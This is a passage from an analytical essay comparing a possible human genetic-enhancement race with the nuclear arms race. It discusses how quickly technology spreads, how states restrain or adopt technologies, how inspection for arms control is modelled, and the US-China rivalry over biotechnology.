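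Gene editing would take effect far more slowly than an atomic bomb, which has its full effect on the day it is ready. An edited embryo would take about 20 years to add one unusually capable young adult to a workforce of millions, and rivals would have most of that time to notice and respond. Kuntz (2022), in *Genomes*, expects that producing adults with chosen physical or intellectual traits would take many generations, if anyone could do it at all.

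General Groves could tell the physicists of the Manhattan Project what to work on and forbid them to publish. No government has such control over gene editing, because most new ideas come from universities, start-ups and drug companies, which depend on publishing, patenting and selling them. Kuntz thinks the Pentagon would always lag behind the outside world if it tried to reproduce this work internally. A state could still run a secret enhancement programme, but it would mostly be using tools that everyone else had too.

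### How quickly others can copy

In June 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues described how to program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place. By January 2013 several laboratories in the United States and South Korea had used it in human cells. A year later a Chinese team reported gene-edited monkeys, and in October 2016 doctors in Chengdu became the first to give a patient CRISPR-edited cells. This was little more than four years after the technique was published, and Chinese scientists could learn it from journals without needing a spy like Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union.

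Even with help from the spy Klaus Fuchs, the Soviet Union took about as long to copy the plutonium bomb as the United States had taken to build it, because it had to build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium. A laboratory that wants to use CRISPR can order the necessary DNA by post from Addgene, a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts. Skill still matters, especially in handling embryos, but fertility clinics in most countries already employ people who have it.

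A leading country would find it hard to keep its list of useful edits secret for long, because every successfully edited person would carry the changes in nearly every cell. If thousands of children had the same unusual variants, a rival could sequence some of their genomes, compare them with those of other people of similar ancestry and work out what the clinics had changed. Moving second may even be an advantage, because the rival would also learn which edits had made children ill without having tried them on its own children.

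In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) argues more generally that technologies spread faster when they have commercial uses. Few countries can imitate stealth aircraft, which are complex and expensive and have only military uses. Railways gave nineteenth-century armies a large advantage, but merchants wanted them for moving goods, so companies built dense networks in many countries and no army could keep a lasting lead. Horowitz expects AI that does narrow tasks to spread quickly if it follows the same pattern as railways, which would reduce the advantage of being first. Gene editing has a large medical market and should spread in a similar way.

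Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, dispute this reasoning for general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers. To electrify, an army needs engineers, suppliers and a power industry as well as generators, and it has to draw most of these from the civilian economy. Finding all the uses takes decades. In 1904 Russia became the first country to use electronic countermeasures in combat, but its electrical industry was weak and its armed forces fell behind Britain's in using electricity generally. They kept up in submarines, a much narrower technology. Even rich countries can lag for a long time. Ding and Dafoe calculate that between 2000 and 2005 the United States used computers at nearly twice the rate of Japan.

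Gene editing only partly fits the definition of a general-purpose technology. It keeps improving and works well with other technologies, such as DNA sequencing and machine learning, but a general-purpose technology must also have a very wide range of uses. The definition excludes aircraft engines because their uses are too narrow, and the uses of human gene editing seem at least as narrow. Biotechnology as a whole is a better candidate, since companies use it to make drugs, crops, fuels and materials.

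Their argument therefore implies that a cautious government should maintain its laboratories, drug factories and training programmes while it waits. If it let them decline, it could read a rival's published results and still be unable to use them. A country that keeps a strong biotechnology industry, which it would want anyway for the medicines, loses little by adopting gene editing late and does not need to enhance anyone in the meantime.

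### Whether states usually copy

Waltz expected states to imitate successful military methods fairly quickly. Horowitz replies that this depends on how much an innovation costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it mainly as a way to launch aircraft to spot targets for battleships. American and Japanese officers, who were less committed to the battleship, realised that the aircraft themselves could attack. The Soviet Union tried for decades to operate carriers this way and failed. Horowitz noted in CNAS's *Special Abu Muqawama Q&A* (2010) that very few countries had ever adopted the practice.

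Genetic enhancement would be cheap by comparison, but families would have to change more than any navy did. An admiral can order officers to retrain, whereas a government that wanted enhanced children would have to get couples to go through IVF, which is unpleasant and often fails, even if they could conceive without it. China has coerced parents before, and Kuntz suggests that its long history may also make projects lasting several generations seem more plausible there. But a civilisation's age is weak evidence of its government's patience. The one-child policy lasted about 35 years, and since abandoning it the Chinese government has had little success persuading couples to have more children.

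The best statistical evidence that competition pushes states to adopt technology comes from Milner and Solstad. They followed twenty technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. For each year they measured how concentrated the world's population, industry and military strength were in a few states. When this concentration was one standard deviation below its average, countries increased their use of new technology by 5.6 per cent a year instead of 4.26 per cent. Over ten years, use would grow by nearly three-quarters instead of about half.

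Milner and Solstad explain this by domestic politics. New technologies threaten existing businesses and jobs, so the people who would lose from them lobby to keep them out. A government that feels secure often gives in, but one that fears its neighbours has a reason to resist. They find that such fear helped persuade Swedish leaders to promote the country's first railways.

This supports part of the matching argument, since rivalry seems to speed adoption in general. But the study covered twenty technologies that many countries came to use widely, so it could not have included one that governments considered and rejected. Railways and telephones were also worth having even without rivals. The study therefore provides a good deal of evidence about how fast countries adopt useful technologies, but very little about whether they adopt a dangerous one because a rival might.

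Matthijs Maas has been collecting cases that such data leave out, and has listed about 160 candidate examples of technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned. Many still need closer study. The list includes Edward Teller's plan for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and a Soviet computer network that might have become an early internet. Maas argues on Verfassungsblog that people underestimate restraint because they forget the weapons that states planned but never built. However, the motives in these cases vary widely, and a committee's decision to cancel a computer network over money or influence does not show that governments can resist a decisive weapon.

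Maas also identifies conditions that seem to have made restraint easier: a long and uncertain path to a working product, nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. Genetic enhancement has a long and uncertain path and, in many countries, is publicly disliked. But companies can make money from treating disease while they develop the techniques, and no single institution could cancel the work. This suggests that governments may refrain from enhancing their populations for a long time, even as the techniques steadily improve.

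*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the research group AI Impacts, examines three cases of restraint despite large potential benefits: reflecting sunlight to cool the planet, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. According to the paper, reflecting sunlight might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research. In all three cases, limits on using the technology also slowed its development, because people learn to make things cheaper and safer by using them. Bans on pregnancies with edited embryos have the same effect, since nobody can find out what most edits do to a person without creating a person who has them.

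AI Impacts questions whether anyone in a position to act in these cases could have kept much of the benefit. The same question applies to enhancement. If an unusually gifted Chinese scientist invented a cancer drug, patients in America would benefit too. Parents who went through IVF might also gain more from it than the government that encouraged them. This makes enhancement less tempting for a state, though it may still tempt parents.

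Restraint based on a scientific taboo can also weaken suddenly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on research into cooling the planet, papers on the subject increased more than twentyfold within two years. The taboo on heritable editing could weaken in a similar way if a few prominent scientists decided it was safe.

### Inspecting clinics

Gene editing is done in so many ordinary workplaces that it is easy to copy and a ban on it would be hard to enforce. Greely made this point about evading a ban in reply to Metzl. Someone who fears a genetic race can accept the points above about waiting and still object that no country could be sure its rivals had stopped.

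Inspectors could in principle go anywhere, but *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that inspections thorough enough to deter cheating may also reveal too much. The inspecting state might then gain more by using the information in an attack or an arms race than by keeping the agreement. If the inspected state cannot safely allow the openness needed to deter cheating, the two states cannot make a deal.

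Iraq, for example, had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow him. The United States took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, and invaded in 2003.

A simplified version of their model shows how much inspection a deal needs. Suppose that in any one year a state that cheats has a chance r of completing the weapon, and that inspectors have a chance q of detecting an unfinished attempt. Cheating costs c a year, and the weapon is worth G to its owner. If others discover the cheating, either by inspection or because the weapon appears, the deal ends and the cheat loses the benefits it was getting, worth R. Ignoring the lower value of future gains, a state will keep its promise if

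[r + q(1 − r)] × R ≥ rG − c.

If r is 0.1, R is 10 and c is 1, inspectors must detect about eight attempts in nine when the weapon is worth 100, but only a third when it is worth 50. If it is worth 20 or less, the deal holds without inspection. If the inspected state would be dangerously exposed when q rose above one half, it could safely agree to give up the weapon worth 50 but not the one worth 100.

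A state that secretly enhanced some of its children would gain little for decades, so a ban on enhancement probably belongs near the bottom of this range. The ban might not survive if someone found an edit that would quickly give a country a large benefit.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection gave away no other secrets, two states could always make a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could make the inspection as thorough as they needed. The third premise of the matching argument, that nobody can check a rival's promise, therefore often depends on what states will let others see, which can change. According to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"*, Vaynman argues in her 2026 book that new leaders or social unrest can create openings for arms control between enemies.

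Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe have also compared 24 military technologies to see which ones states manage to control. Almost every military technology is dual-use to some degree, so dual use alone explains little about which ones can be controlled. Vaynman and Volpe ask how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors need closer access when the uses look alike, and they will see more that is unrelated to the treaty when the technology is widespread.

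Rockets show how much the appearance of a technology matters to arms control. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because Soviet satellites and warheads used the same boosters and launch sites. American negotiators wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets still stood on large open launch pads. The two governments could tell them apart in satellite images, and they agreed to limit long-range missiles without inspectors.

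Nuclear power presents the opposite combination. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside to check. But they learn very little there about the country's tanks or aircraft, and most governments have therefore accepted international inspections. Talks on anti-satellite weapons failed repeatedly in the 1970s and 1980s because they faced both difficulties. A spacecraft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one, and by then satellites served so much of the armed forces and the economy that inspections could have revealed other secrets.

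Vaynman and Volpe put biotechnology since 1953 in this worst category, along with drones and cyber weapons. The only agreement in the category is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Gene editing is also hard to judge by appearance, because the same equipment could be used to treat an inherited disease or to edit for endurance. An inspector would need to read patients' records and companies' technical files to know which a clinic was doing.

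Gene editing in people may be a little easier to inspect than biotechnology in general. Armed forces make almost no use of it, so inspectors would mostly threaten medical privacy and trade secrets. Chemical companies had similar worries about the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 and pressed for limits on inspection, but governments still agreed on a treaty with inspectors.

A clear rule would help as well. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, find that bans work better when the line is clear, as with the rule against using poison gas, when the weapon has little military value, and when only a few countries have to agree. A ban on pregnancies with edited embryos would be clear, but a ban on enhancement would not, since lowering a healthy person's risk of heart disease could count as either prevention or enhancement. Dozens of countries have clinics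 that could break such a ban, so many governments would have to agree to it.

Gene editing also differs greatly from the bomb in how large a violation must be to matter. A single hidden bomb could destroy a city, but it would take far more than one hidden clinic to change the balance between great powers. In a country with as many births as the United States, enhancing 1 per cent of children would mean editing about 36,000 a year. Thousands of doctors and nurses and tens of thousands of parents would have to take part, and many of the parents would talk. A government could perhaps hide several hundred edited children, far more than He Jiankui did, but it would struggle to hide a programme large enough to change that balance.

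### Racing without deciding to

Truman decided on the hydrogen bomb at a single short meeting, but countries might enter a genetic race without any such meeting. A health ministry could pay for embryo testing to prevent a serious disease, then extend it to common diseases to save money. A regulator could approve an edit against heart attacks because clinics abroad were already selling it. Each decision might be sensible, and none would require anyone to claim that a rival was about to win. After 30 years, two countries might have gone a long way towards enhancing their populations without either government choosing to race.

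Small advantages can accumulate in the same way. If better biotechnology let one economy grow 0.1 percentage points faster each year, after 30 years it would be about 3 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been. If its rival copied the improvements after ten years and then grew just as fast, the gap would stop at about 1 per cent. With an advantage of 0.5 points, the gaps would be about 16 and 5 per cent. These are large sums of money, but the rival never faces a sudden defeat. It can keep checking whether it is falling behind and change its policy if it is.

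The competition between the United States and China over biotechnology already looks something like this. Kuntz wrote in 2022 that an American company had a near-monopoly on the machines that read DNA, while American hospitals and researchers relied on subsidised Chinese companies for cheap, large-scale sequencing. American intelligence agencies worried that this gave China access to Americans' genetic data. ChinaFile's *Closing the U.S. to Chinese Biotech Would Do Far More Harm Than Good* (2022) reported that China's national gene bank held more than 27 million biological samples.

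In May 2021 Senator Marco Rubio proposed barring the main American funder of medical research from supporting organisations linked to China. Scott Moore and Abigail Coplin opposed such measures in a ChinaFile article, arguing that biotechnology depends on collaboration across borders more than other high-tech industries do, particularly collaboration between the United States and China.

The congressional commission that warned about genetically enhanced troops in April 2025 wrote mostly about industry. It said that the United States had to act within three years or risk falling behind for good, and recommended spending at least $15 billion over five years on research, manufacturing, data and training. The commission argued for matching rivals in factories and skills, but did not propose that the United States enhance its own population.

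Congress addressed Chinese suppliers in the BIOSECURE Act. The House of Representatives passed a version in September 2024 that named five companies, including the sequencing firm BGI and the drug contractor WuXi AppTec, but the Senate did not. A revised version became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence bill. It restricts federal agencies from buying biotechnology equipment and services from listed companies, or from contractors that use them for government work. Congress left the White House budget office to draw up the list within a year and allowed time for existing contracts to run out.

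Both governments have also restricted trade and the movement of data and samples. In March 2025 China barred Illumina, the leading American maker of sequencing machines, from selling them in the country. That June the FDA said it would halt new trials that sent Americans' cells to China or other hostile countries for genetic engineering. Neither government has justified these measures by claiming to need genetically improved citizens.

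The fear of dependence behind the American measures has some basis. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's trade association, surveyed its members in 2024 and found that 79 per cent had at least one contract with a Chinese manufacturer. It said replacing these suppliers could take up to eight years. Its members had an interest in a slow transition, but building and licensing a drug factory does take years. Losing these suppliers would hurt American patients long before any genetically enhanced children in a rival country grew up. That loss is also the main reason a late start on gene editing could be expensive.
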